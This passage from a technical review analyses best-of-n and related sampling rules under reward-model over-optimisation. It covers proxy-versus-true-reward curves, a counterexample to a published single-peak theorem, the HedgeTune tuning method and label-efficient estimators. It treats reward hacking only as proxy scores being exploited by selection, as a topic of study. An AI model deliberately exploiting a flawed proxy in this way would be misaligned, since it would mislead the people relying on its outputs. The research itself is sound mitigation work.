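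Among rules with the same mean percentile, those with lower KL divergence give less true reward. They use more answers and put more winners at the extreme top, where this profile is worst. Comparing the rules at equal KL divergence instead makes little difference, since best-of-n would still give about 0.735. If true quality rose fastest near the very top, the rules that use more answers would give more true reward.

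*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* likewise warns that rules with equal KL divergence can have different gains. It also writes best-of-n as a tilt. The best-of-n density n·u^(n−1) is proportional to e^((n−1)·ln u), so best-of-n tilts by the logarithm of the percentile instead of the percentile itself. Best-of-n is therefore the optimal rule for raising the average of ln u at the smallest KL divergence. Neither kind of optimality applies to true reward, which depends on m(u), because neither rule takes m(u) into account.

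When several answers tie for the top score, all of these rules approach an even choice among them as selection gets stricter. If a judge gives full marks to a tenth of all answers, no value of n, λ or μ can push the KL divergence above ln 10, about 2.3. Coarse scores therefore put a crude limit on over-optimisation, though they don't guarantee that the answers with full marks are good.

### Random n cannot beat the best fixed n

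Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-n as needing little compute but being coarse. It is coarse when n is small. Going from one answer to two raises the mean percentile of the chosen answer from 0.50 to 0.67 and the KL divergence from 0 to 0.19, and best-of-n can't produce values in between. A third answer raises them to 0.75 and 0.43. At n = 100, one more answer makes almost no difference. Best-of-Poisson can produce the intermediate values because its parameter μ doesn't have to be a whole number.

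Best-of-Poisson is useful for hitting a particular KL divergence or win rate, but it doesn't help with true reward. It uses best-of-1 on some prompts, best-of-2 on others, and so on, so its expected true reward is a weighted average of f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f(n) is the expected true reward of best-of-n. An average can't exceed its largest value, so whatever the profile, some fixed n does at least as well as best-of-Poisson with the best possible μ. The same applies to the tilted distribution on percentiles, which is also an average of best-of-n rules, with n drawn from a Poisson distribution and redrawn whenever it is zero.

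For the invented profile, best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.739 with μ ≈ 8, and the tilted distribution peaks at 0.738 with λ ≈ 9. The coarse rule, best-of-8, scores slightly higher at 0.746 and uses the fewest answers.

A weighted coin toss between drawing five answers and six also gives fractional control, without a Poisson distribution. With an average of about 5.27 answers, the mean percentile is 0.840 and the KL divergence is at most 0.850, so this method comes close to best-of-Poisson with less computation.

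### What softening costs

Choosing less strictly from a large pool can recover most of the true reward that best-of-n would lose. In the invented profile, softening best-of-64 with λ ≈ 9 on percentiles raises true reward from 0.60 to about 0.74. But best-of-8 does slightly better with an eighth of the answers. The soft rule requires generating all 64 answers, yet forgoes much of the selection they make possible.

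Khalaf and colleagues tested softening in a synthetic experiment. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, then altered the proxy so that it ranked the best summaries in reverse. They measured how often the chosen summary's true reward exceeded that of a random summary by at least 10%. Even when only the top 5% were ranked in reverse, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ improved on best-of-n by 10% on this measure from about n = 50 onwards.

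The comparison uses the same n for both rules. It shows that softening the selection is clearly better with a pool of 50 or more answers, but not whether a user who can choose n should prefer a large, softened pool to a small one. In the experiments with trained reward models, softened selection with a suitable λ and best-of-n with a tuned n reached the same peak true reward.

Drawing fewer answers is a way of choosing less strictly from a larger pool, without having to generate the answers that would be left out. If 64 answers already exist, choosing 8 at random and returning the highest-scoring of those is exactly best-of-8. The top-scoring answer of the 64 is returned if it is among the 8, which has a probability of 12.5%, and the second-highest-scoring answer is returned with a probability of 11.1%.

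Unlike a smaller n, soft best-of-n responds to the gaps between scores. When the top two scores are close, it chooses between those answers almost equally, and when one answer scores far higher, it nearly always takes that one. For this reason, the limit on random n doesn't apply to soft best-of-n with a small pool. If true reward falls steeply only at the very top, a little softening can do better than every fixed n. For example, with the profile u − 2.69u²⁰, the best fixed choice is n = 2, and softening it with λ = 20 on percentiles raises true reward from 0.422 to 0.424.

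A gain of that size would rarely justify adding a second parameter, because tuning it requires true rewards. Softening makes more sense when n is fixed, for example by a provider that returns a set number of answers per request, or when large differences in score reflect large differences in quality. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that softening helps most when the reward model is poor, but a user with a poor reward model has just as much reason to try a smaller n first.

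## Is there always a single best setting?

As n increases, true reward can rise, fall, and then rise far above its first peak. A user who tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first fall in true reward, may therefore miss a much better setting. This stopping rule would be safe if true reward never had more than one peak, which Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove for any true reward. Their proof has a gap, and the claim is false. A weaker result does hold: if the percentile profile m(u) has a single peak, f(n) has at most one.

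### The claim

Theorem 1 in the June 2025 version of the paper covers selection rules with one parameter θ, such as n in best-of-n or μ in best-of-Poisson. It places two conditions on p_θ(u), the density of the selected answer's proxy percentile.

The first is a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that the density at a stricter setting divided by the density at a looser one must rise with u. For best-of-16 and best-of-4 the ratio is 4u¹², so the best of 16 answers is about 1/1,000 as likely as the best of 4 to be a median answer and four times as likely to be one at the very top.

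The other condition is that the score function increases with u. This is a term from statistics and has nothing to do with the reward model's scores. It means the rate at which the logarithm of a density changes with its parameter. For best-of-n,

ψ(u, n) = 1/n + ln u,

which is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. If n increases slightly, percentiles below that point become rarer among the winners and percentiles above it become more common. At n = 4 the crossover is at about 0.78.

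Best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and the tilted distribution on percentiles all meet both conditions. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, f is either monotone or has exactly one interior extremum (a peak or a trough). Requiring non-negative rewards excludes almost nothing, since adding a constant to every true reward shifts f without moving its peaks. In their conference slides, they state the result informally for every "greedy" method, meaning one in which a higher θ makes answers with a high proxy reward more likely.

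### The gap in the proof

The proof uses the variation-diminishing theorem, which the mathematician Samuel Karlin set out in a 1968 book. The case that matters here has a short proof. Take a function h(u) that is negative below some point c and positive above it, and let F(θ) be its average over the density p_θ. Dividing by p_θ(c) doesn't change the sign:

F(θ) / p_θ(c) = ∫₀¹ h(u) · p_θ(u)/p_θ(c) du.

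Because of the monotone likelihood ratio, raising θ increases p_θ(u)/p_θ(c) for every u above c and reduces it for every u below c, so the positive part of the integral grows and the negative part shrinks. F can therefore change sign at most once, and only from negative to positive.

Khalaf and colleagues argue as follows:

1. The derivative of p_θ with respect to θ is ψ times p_θ, so f′(θ) = ∫₀¹ m(u) · ψ(u, θ) · p_θ(u) du.
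2. The profile m is never negative, and ψ changes sign once, from negative to positive. So the product m·ψ changes sign at most once.
3. By Karlin's theorem, f′(θ) then changes sign at most once, so f has at most one peak or trough.

Step 3 is wrong because Karlin's theorem requires the same function h at every θ, but here h is m·ψ, and ψ depends on θ. In best-of-n, ψ changes sign at e^(−1/n), which moves from 0.72 at n = 3 to 0.94 at n = 15. Good answers at the 78th percentile therefore add to the slope of f at n = 3 and subtract from it at n = 15. The winners move up the percentiles as n grows, but so does the region where m·ψ is positive.

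If step 3 were correct, over-optimisation would also be impossible. Karlin's theorem fixes the order of the signs, so true reward could fall and then rise, but it could never rise and then fall. The invented profile from the first section, which peaks at n = 8, contradicts this.

### A counterexample

The theorem itself fails too. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the reward model puts all the right answers in two bands, one between the 50th and 80th percentiles and the other in the top 1%. The profile m(u) is then 1 on those bands and 0 elsewhere. The best of n answers lies below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so

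f(n) = 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Probability that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.202 |
| 15 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.395 |
| 100 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0.993 |

With two or three answers, the selected answer often comes from the lower band. With 15, it usually comes from the wrong answers between the 80th and 99th percentiles, and the result is worse than taking a single answer. With 500, the pool almost always contains an answer from the top 1%. The curve therefore has a peak at n = 3 and a trough at n = 15, but the theorem allows only one or the other.

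The sharp edges of the bands don't cause this, since they can be rounded off with an arbitrarily small change in f. Best-of-Poisson has the same problem. On the same profile, its true reward peaks at 0.383 with μ ≈ 1.8, falls to 0.187 near μ = 14.5, and then rises towards 1.

The example also shows a problem with the definition of reward hacking, which requires a setting that beats every higher one. If the user can sample at most 53 answers, n = 3 is such a setting and reward hacking occurs. If the limit is 54 or more, no such setting exists, because true reward has risen back above 0.417 by then and is still rising. Under the definition, reward hacking then does not occur, even though going from 3 answers to 15 cuts the success rate by more than half.

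Mixing different kinds of prompts can produce a profile like this one. Suppose that on half of the prompts the right answers are exactly those between the 50th and 80th percentiles, and on the other half they are those in the top 1%. The first group does best at n = 2, while the second keeps improving as n grows. Their average is half of the f(n) above, so its peak and trough occur at the same values of n. *Whether or Where?* warns more generally that an easy group of prompts that peaks early and a hard group that peaks late can give an average profile with several turning points, even if each prompt's own profile has only one.

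On a single prompt, average true reward can fall and then recover when error depends on quality. This happens at very high scores in the light-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, where only mediocre answers get an error. The recovery has no practical value, because fewer than one answer in a million scores above 10, and the average true reward at that score is still only about 0.56.

### What a single-peaked profile guarantees

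The correct result starts from the value of one more answer. Suppose that n answers already exist and we draw another. It changes the outcome only if it beats the current best, and the expected true reward then changes by however much m rises or falls between the two percentiles. A given percentile u lies between them if all n earlier answers are below u and the new one is above it, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). Adding up over all u gives

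f(n+1) − f(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) · m′(u) du.

If m jumps at some u, the jump contributes its size times uⁿ(1 − u). This weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), which is about 0.91 when n = 10, so whether an eleventh answer helps depends mainly on whether m is rising or falling around the 91st percentile.

For the counterexample, m jumps up at 0.5, down at 0.8 and up again at 0.99, and the gain from one more answer is

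0.5·0.5ⁿ − 0.2·0.8ⁿ + 0.01·0.99ⁿ.

The first term shrinks fastest and the last one slowest. The total is positive for n = 1 and 2, negative from 3 to 14, and positive from 15 onwards.

Suppose m rises up to some percentile u* and falls after it. Dividing the gain by (u*)ⁿ leaves its sign unchanged and turns the weight into (u/u*)ⁿ(1 − u). As n grows, this weight shrinks at percentiles below u* and grows at those above it, so the rising part of the profile counts for less and the falling part for more. Once an additional answer stops helping, no later one can help, so f has at most one peak and stopping at the first decline is optimal. *Whether or Where?* gives this proof, which is essentially Karlin's argument applied to m′, a function that doesn't change with n.

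The same paper proves that f never has more turning points than m, so selection can remove turning points from the profile but can't add any. The counterexample reaches this limit because f and m each have two.

The argument carries over to best-of-Poisson. Differentiating its distribution function u·e^(−μ(1−u)) gives

f′(μ) = ∫₀¹ u(1 − u) · e^(−μ(1−u)) · m′(u) du,

and the exponential shifts weight towards high percentiles just as uⁿ does. A single-peaked profile therefore gives at most one peak in μ as well.

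### The four regimes

If f could change direction at most once, it would have one of four shapes. Khalaf and colleagues name these shapes and give a rule that uses the slopes of m at its two ends to tell them apart.

| Regime | True reward as selection gets stricter | Slope of m at u = 0 | Slope of m at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises throughout | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
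| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Positive | Negative |
| Late recovery ("reward grokking") | Falls, then rises | Negative | Positive |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

The names for these regimes are useful, and late recovery does occur in experiments, as the next section shows. But the rule for telling the regimes apart doesn't work, because the slope at u = 0 has almost no effect. The slope at u = 1 does determine what happens when n is very large, since nearly all winners are then close to the top. The derivation assumes that the selected answers cluster near percentile 0 at the weakest setting, but the weakest setting of best-of-n is n = 1, where they are spread evenly over all percentiles. In the formula for one more answer, the second answer gives the slope at each percentile a weight of u(1 − u), which is largest at the median and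 zero at both ends.

Two simple profiles show how far off the rule can be:

- m(u) = (u − 0.1)² falls over the lowest tenth of answers and rises over the rest. The table predicts late recovery. In fact true reward rises from 0.243 at n = 1 to 0.377 at n = 2 and keeps rising.
- m(u) = 1 − (u − 0.3)² rises at the bottom and falls at the top. The table predicts reward hacking, with an initial gain. In fact true reward drops from 0.877 to 0.810 with the second answer and never recovers.

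The counterexample with two bands is flat at both ends, so it satisfies the conditions for steady gain and for immediate decline at once.

### Does a second answer help?

A better test for the start of the curve comes from comparing n = 2 with n = 1. The density of the winner's percentile is 2u for the best of two and 1 for a single answer, so

f(2) − f(1) = ∫₀¹ m(u)(2u − 1) du = 2·Cov(u, m(u)),

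since the average of u is ½. A second answer helps only if true reward is positively correlated with proxy percentile. There is no need to estimate m first, because the covariance of u with m(u) equals its covariance with the true rewards of individual answers.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the test has an even plainer form. Let p be the share of right answers to a prompt, and A the probability that the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. Two answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, best-of-2 picks the right one with probability A, while a random choice would pick it half the time. So

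f(2) − f(1) = 2p(1 − p)(A − ½).

Suppose each answer is right with probability p = 0.6, and the reward model prefers a right answer to a wrong one with probability A = 0.7. Having the reward model choose between two answers then raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points over generating just one. The second answer lowers accuracy whenever the reward model prefers wrong answers to right ones more than half the time. Many reward model benchmarks report this pairwise accuracy, A, so in effect they measure the value of going from one answer to two.

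The test needs relatively few true rewards because every answer drawn at random from the reference model helps to estimate the covariance. If about half the answers are right, 1,000 labelled answers give an estimate of f(2) − f(1) with a standard error of about 0.009, but estimating f(256) from the same sample is far harder.

Passing the test does not guarantee that true reward will keep rising as n grows. In one group of simulations in *Whether or Where?*, the scorer's errors varied most on the worst answers. In one of these simulations, the scorer ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but true reward still peaked and then fell.

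If m changes direction at most once, the rule works with the covariance in place of the slope at u = 0 in the table. The sign of the covariance shows whether f starts by rising or falling, the slope of m near the top shows how f ends, and f changes direction at most once in between. For example, if m falls near the top, a positive covariance means reward hacking and a negative covariance means immediate decline. If m changes direction more than once, how f starts and ends doesn't determine what happens in the middle, as in the counterexample, where f rises at both the start and the end.

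*Whether or Where?* also gives some idea of how common the falling regimes are. It tests 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. This was the only one of the 65 combinations to meet the paper's strict test for a rise followed by a fall. Three other reward models did best at n = 1 on the same problems. By n = 32, Nemotron-340B had lost 7.6 points, Starling-7B 16.5 and InternLM2-7B 17.1. By the formula above, these three must on balance have scored wrong programs higher than right ones. Testing only large values of n would show a loss in all four cases, but it would not reveal that the best n is two for Eurus and one for the others.

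### Searching when there may be several peaks

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, assumes that f has a single peak and searches for a setting where its slope is zero. In the counterexample, the slope is zero at a peak near n = 2.6 and at a trough near n = 14.5, so a search that starts in the wrong place can return the trough. Rounded to 15 answers, the trough setting gives a success rate of 17.5%, compared with 31% without selection.

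Increasing n from 1 and stopping at the first decline in true reward is safer. If the estimates of true reward are accurate, this search can't do worse than a single answer, because it increases n only while true reward is rising. In the counterexample, it returns n = 3 and misses the higher true reward available from n = 54 upwards. But that gain requires at least 18 times as many answers, so n = 3 may well be the better choice for a user who pays for each one.

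Noise is a more common reason for stopping in the wrong place. In the simulations with Laplace error in *Whether or Where?*, true reward can't fall with n, yet several of the measured curves, each from 20,000 simulated pools, peaked before n = 512. Where a curve is nearly flat, small random errors are enough to produce a decline, so a search that stops at the first decline, however small, will often stop too early. This loses little true reward if the curve has leveled off, but can lose more if it is still rising slowly.

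A user who has true rewards for a stored pool of answers doesn't need to stop at the first decline. The pool gives an estimate of f at every n up to its size, so the user can calculate the whole curve and take its highest point, allowing for noise. Plotting the curve is also useful. If it has more than one clear peak, the prompts may be of different kinds, and a separate n for each kind can do better than a compromise. In the mixture above, the first group gets 0.39 at n = 2 and almost nothing at n = 500, while the second gets 0.02 at n = 2 and 0.99 at n = 500.

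Measuring a whole curve still can't rule out a recovery or a collapse at larger n. Suppose true reward lies between 0 and 1, and two profiles agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of answers. Their values of f(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, the chance that a pool contains at least one answer from that top fraction. When δ is 0.1%, this bound is about 3 percentage points at n = 32 and 63 at n = 1,000. Two reward models can therefore look almost the same with up to 32 answers per prompt, even if one leads to excellent answers at n = 1,000 and the other to terrible ones.

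## How is the best setting computed when true rewards are available?

If every answer in a calibration set has both a proxy and a true reward, the best setting takes little computation to find. Khalaf and colleagues use HedgeTune, which searches for the setting where the slope of the true-reward curve f is zero. One can also estimate f at every n and choose the n where the estimate is highest. This uses the same data, is simpler, and avoids several ways HedgeTune can go wrong.

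### HedgeTune step by step

1. Draw answers to a set of prompts from the reference model, and record the proxy reward and the true reward of each.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u.
3. Choose a selection rule with a parameter θ, such as n in best-of-n. Its density p_θ(u) gives the distribution of the selected answer's percentile, and ψ(u, θ) is the rate at which the logarithm of that density changes with θ.
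4. Estimate the slope of f from the M calibration answers, where r_i is the true reward of answer i and u_i its percentile: R(θ) = (1/M) · Σ r_i · ψ(u_i, θ) · p_θ(u_i).
5. Find the θ at which R(θ) = 0, using a standard method such as bisection or Newton's method.
6. For best-of-n, round the result to the nearest whole number.

The algorithm needs only scores, so it works with a language model used through a paid API. In their slides, Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a one-time offline calibration for any language model and any proxy. However, the user has to calibrate again if a new language model, a new reward model or a different mix of prompts changes the percentile profile m(u).

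The HedgeTune paper suggests getting the true rewards from a language model judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. HedgeTune then finds the n whose answers get the highest scores from that model, so any bias in the scores also biases the choice of n.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when the calibration set contains many prompts. The percentile has to compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt, but the published steps specify only a set of prompt–answer pairs and don't mention this. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with answers that are all right and all score high, and the other half are hard, with answers that are all wrong and all score low. If the user ranks all the answers together, m(u) is 0 below the median and 1 above it, and the predicted success rate at n = 4 is 94%. The real success rate is 50% at every n, because choosing among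 answers to the same prompt doesn't affect whether the chosen answer is right.

### The conditions for n, λ and μ

For best-of-n, the slope is zero when

∫₀¹ m(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

At the best n, increasing n slightly would gain as much true reward above percentile e^(−1/n) as it would lose below it.

Best-of-Poisson has a similar condition:

∫₀¹ m(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) · (1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u)) du = 0.

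The first bracket is negative at low percentiles and positive at high ones, so this is again a balance between gains near the top and losses further down.

In soft best-of-n, raising λ moves probability from the lower-scoring answers in the pool to the higher-scoring ones. This helps as long as the higher-scoring answers in the same pool tend to be better. If V is the percentile of the selected answer, the condition is

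E_pools[ Cov(m(V), V | pool) ] = 0,

which means working out the covariance within each pool, using the current selection probabilities, and then averaging over pools.

The main text of the June 2025 version gives a simpler formula, Cov(m(V), V) = 0, without the restriction to a single pool. This formula is correct for the tilted distribution, which soft best-of-n approaches as the pool grows. It is wrong for small pools because it also counts chance differences in answer scores between pools, which λ doesn't affect. The derivation in the appendix has the correct condition.

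### A worked example

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a profile proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward is close to zero for the lower half of the answers, peaks at u = 12/13, about the 92nd percentile, and drops to zero at the top.

The integral for f(n) can be done by hand:

∫₀¹ u¹²(1 − u) · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+12) − n/(n+13) = n / ((n+12)(n+13)).

The scaling multiplies this by about 33.97. The slope has the same sign as 156 − n², so it is zero at n = √156 ≈ 12.49, which rounds to 12. The true reward is exactly the same at n = 12 and n = 13.

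| n | Mean proxy percentile | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.929 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.27 |

Even at the best n, the true reward is only 0.68, compared with 1 for the best answers. The winner's percentile varies from pool to pool, so many winners fall above or below the good region. Since n is already optimal, raising the reward further would take a better reward model or a different selection rule.

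The peak is also wide. Any n from 8 to 19 gives at least 95% of the maximum, so a user with only a rough idea of the profile would do nearly as well as one who knows it exactly. Best-of-Poisson reaches 0.667 at μ ≈ 12.4, slightly below the value for best-of-12.

At n = 12, the average winner sits at percentile 12/13, exactly where the profile peaks. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing n so that n/(n+1) is the percentile with the highest true reward. The rule also correctly gives about 8 for the invented profile u − ½u²⁰. It fails when true reward falls steeply beyond the peak. For example, the profile u − 2.69u²⁰ peaks at the 81st percentile, which suggests n = 4, but the best n is 2.

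HedgeTune found the right setting for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson in this example. This confirms the formulas, but the algorithm was given the exact profile, which real users have to estimate from labelled answers.

### Where root-finding goes wrong

HedgeTune can return a minimum of true reward instead of a maximum, and this could happen even if the single-peak theorem were true. The theorem allows true reward to fall and then rise, in which case the only root is the worst setting. If true reward only rises or only falls, there is no root, and the best setting is at one end of the range.

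The choice of root-finding method also matters. Newton's method uses the slope of R to guess where R reaches zero. In the worked example, the true-reward curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards at n ≈ 25. From any starting point beyond that, Newton's method moves away from the peak. Starting at n = 30, its first step goes to about 104, and later steps go even further. A program that stops when R is small might report a huge n, because R also approaches zero as n grows.

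Bisection is safer because it can only end at a peak, though possibly not the highest one. It starts with an interval where the slope is positive at the left end and negative at the right end, and it repeatedly halves the interval while preserving those signs. If the slope is already negative at n = 1, or still positive at the largest n the user's compute allows, it is better to look at the whole curve instead.

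The sum in step 4 introduces a smaller error. Adding the same constant to every true reward can't change which n is best, but it can change the root that HedgeTune finds. For example, with 100 labelled answers that follow the worked profile exactly, at percentiles 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the computed root is about 12.4, and adding 1 to every true reward raises it to about 15.8. Khalaf and colleagues add a constant in their theory to make all true rewards non-negative. The error shrinks as the number of labelled answers grows, and placing the answers at percentiles 0.005, 0.015 and so on almost removes it.

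The best setting is even harder to compute for soft best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their single-peak theorem doesn't cover it, and they report numerical instability when they estimate its density in the usual way. Part of the difficulty is that as λ grows, one answer in each pool gets nearly all the probability, so the covariance within the pool shrinks towards zero whether or not true reward has peaked. A slope near zero is therefore weak evidence of a peak. If the pool is small enough, the condition for λ may have no finite root, because always taking the top answer is best.

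### Counting subsets instead

A user who has M labelled answers to a prompt can estimate f(n) directly for every n up to M. Any n of these answers form a possible best-of-n pool, so the user can average the winner's true reward over all subsets of size n.

There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the answers from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and let v_i be the true reward of the i-th answer. Answer i wins a subset of size n exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Counting these subsets gives

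estimate of f(n) = Σ v_i · C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Suppose six answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, are wrong, wrong, right, right, right and wrong. There are 15 possible pairs. The third answer has the higher score in two of them, the fourth in three and the fifth in four, so best-of-2 returns a right answer for 9 of the 15 pairs.

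| n | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.00 |

With several prompts, the user computes such a curve for each one, averages the curves, and picks the setting at the highest point. If answers tie on the proxy, each gets the average true reward of the tied group.

The numbers of subsets are enormous when M is large, but the weights are easy to compute without them. The top answer has weight n/M. Going down the list, the weight of answer i − 1 is the weight of answer i multiplied by (i − n)/(i − 1).

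This estimate is correct on average for every n up to M, whatever the shape of f, and it doesn't depend on the single-peak theorem. The user can't mistake a trough for a peak, and adding a constant to the true rewards raises the whole curve without moving its highest point. The estimate also shows how much true reward the user would gain or lose by choosing a different n, which a root alone doesn't show.

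When n is large, the estimate depends on very few answers. At n = M it uses only the top answer to each prompt. At n = M/10 it is about as noisy as an average of 19 answers per prompt, even if M is in the thousands. HedgeTune has the same problem, since it also gives most of the weight to the top few percentiles.

The other rules need little extra work. For best-of-Poisson, the user can average the estimates of f(n), weighted by the Poisson probabilities, if μ is well below M. For soft best-of-n, the user can draw random pools from the stored answers, compute each pool's expected true reward from the selection probabilities, and average the results. Repeating this for a range of λ values gives the whole curve of expected true reward against λ, without estimating a density or a covariance.

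### Reversing the top of the ranking

Khalaf and colleagues used Pythia, a small language model, to generate 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They scored the summaries with a reward model trained on people's preferences between summaries, and treated those scores as the true reward. They then built a proxy that matched the true reward up to a cutoff at the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile and reversed the order of the summaries above it, so they knew where the proxy was wrong.

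They then simulated selection with n up to 1,000, μ up to 50 and λ up to 20. They measured the success rate, which is how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. With both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, this rate rose and then collapsed, and HedgeTune found the peaks.

The collapse is larger than the appendix's description of the reversal implies. In that description, the summaries with the highest proxy rewards are those just above the cutoff. With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, even extremely strict selection would then return a summary better than about 95% of the pool. The summaries with the highest proxy rewards must have been worse than that, perhaps because the experiment used a different formula.

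Some of the 10% gain from softening the selection at n ≈ 50 may be luck. Each success rate comes from 300 simulated selections, so a rate near one half has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The experiment covered 150 values of λ, and the highest of 150 noisy estimates tends to overstate the true rate, which is another instance of the winner's curse. Re-estimating the success rate at the chosen λ with fresh simulated selections would have removed this bias.

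### Trained reward models

In the main experiment, AlpacaRM stood in for the true reward, and the proxies' errors came from their training. The reference model was a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers labeled with AlpacaRM's preferences. In half of the runs, they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They repeated every combination with four random seeds, which produced 32 proxies. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing methods that learn from human feedback.

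True reward often rose and then fell as n grew. This pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Where it happened, a suitable n, μ or λ avoided the fall, and true reward under the soft rule stayed almost flat after its peak.

In some runs, true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was n = 1 or λ = 0. In others, with noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 training pairs, true reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then suddenly rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues leave this late recovery for future work. It is a serious problem for HedgeTune, because the root on such a curve is likely to be the trough. Stopping at the first decline would leave the user at n = 1. Finding the recovery would require estimating the whole curve up to a large n.

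The immediate declines are surprising because they imply a negative correlation between true reward and proxy percentile. These proxies were trained on AlpacaRM's own preferences, and flipping a quarter of the labels at random still leaves three quarters correct. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy's errors may show up early when the training set is large, while a low n may bring a deceptive gain when it is small. That doesn't explain why more data would make a proxy worse than chance, and it fits poorly with findings by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues that more preference data helps. The declines seem at least as likely to come from failed training runs of a very small model.

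This experiment supports tuning in general more than it supports HedgeTune. Khalaf and colleagues say it shows that "traditional hyperparameter search" (trying many values and keeping the best) can find a good setting. They ran it because many developers have preference data but no true rewards.

### Questions with checkable answers

The version presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, also covers tasks where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. In the abstract, Khalaf and colleagues report better trade-offs between true reward and distance from the reference model on mathematics, reasoning and human preferences. In their slides, they name GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and report that tuning helped even with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

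These tests matter because they replace another model's scores with checkable facts, and because the proxies are nearly 200 times the size of the 44-million-parameter ones. The slides plot the results as curves and don't state how many percentage points tuning gained, which a user would need to know to decide whether labelling a calibration set is worthwhile. It is more useful to compare the tuned setting with a sensible default such as n = 8, or with no selection at all, than with a very large n, because almost any moderate setting looks good by comparison when performance collapses at large n.

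### Was the setting tested on new data?

The June 2025 version doesn't describe a test of the chosen setting on held-out data. The summary experiment uses the same 60,000 summaries to find the peak and to measure the true reward there. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, Khalaf and colleagues compute the curves on the 800 prompts and mark the best settings on those same curves.

For the AlpacaFarm experiment, this probably makes little difference to the measured peak, because the curves average about 10 million answers and the peak is flat, so a lucky choice of n could raise it only slightly. It is less certain whether a setting also works for other prompts. The summary experiment can't show this because it uses a single post, and the best n may be different for another post.

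The stored AlpacaFarm data would allow a direct test without new labels. One would randomly split the 800 prompts in half, choose n on one half, and compare its true reward on the other half with that of n = 1, a fixed default, and the best n for that half. The split has to be by prompt, because if answers to the same prompt appeared in both halves, the test would mostly measure whether n works on prompts already used to choose it. Repeating the test with only 20 or 50 prompts for choosing n would show how quickly the choice gets worse when labels are scarce.

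## How can the number of samples be chosen safely from few true labels?

One labelled answer per prompt is enough to estimate the true reward of best-of-n at every n, but the estimate becomes far less precise as n grows, so a large n can look best by luck. Schweisthal and colleagues propose choosing an n above 1 only when the labels give good evidence that it beats a single answer. In their tests, this rule prevents most harmful choices, but less reliably than their theoretical guarantee suggests, because the guarantee assumes more labels than they had for the largest n.

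### What a label is worth at large n

Suppose that the reference model has written one answer to each of M prompts, and that someone has recorded the true reward of each answer. These are ordinary answers, not winners of best-of-n. To estimate f(n), the user gives each answer the weight

w = n·u^(n−1)

and takes the weighted average of the true rewards, which means adding up the weighted rewards and dividing by the sum of the weights. The weight is how much more often best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u than the reference model does. At n = 256, an answer at the 90th percentile has practically no weight, and one at the very top has a weight of 256.

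Statisticians call this importance sampling. They measure the precision it loses by the effective sample size, which here is the number of labelled best-of-n winners that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, derive the usual approximation, M divided by the mean square of the weights. For best-of-n, the mean square is

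∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n−1),

so M labels are worth roughly 2M/n. The last column of the table assumes that about 90% of the selected answers are right.

| n | Mean square weight | What 1,000 labels are worth | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 2.3 | 438 | 1.4 points |
| 16 | 8.3 | 121 | 2.7 points |
| 64 | 32.3 | 31 | 5.4 points |
| 256 | 128.3 | 8 | 10.7 points |

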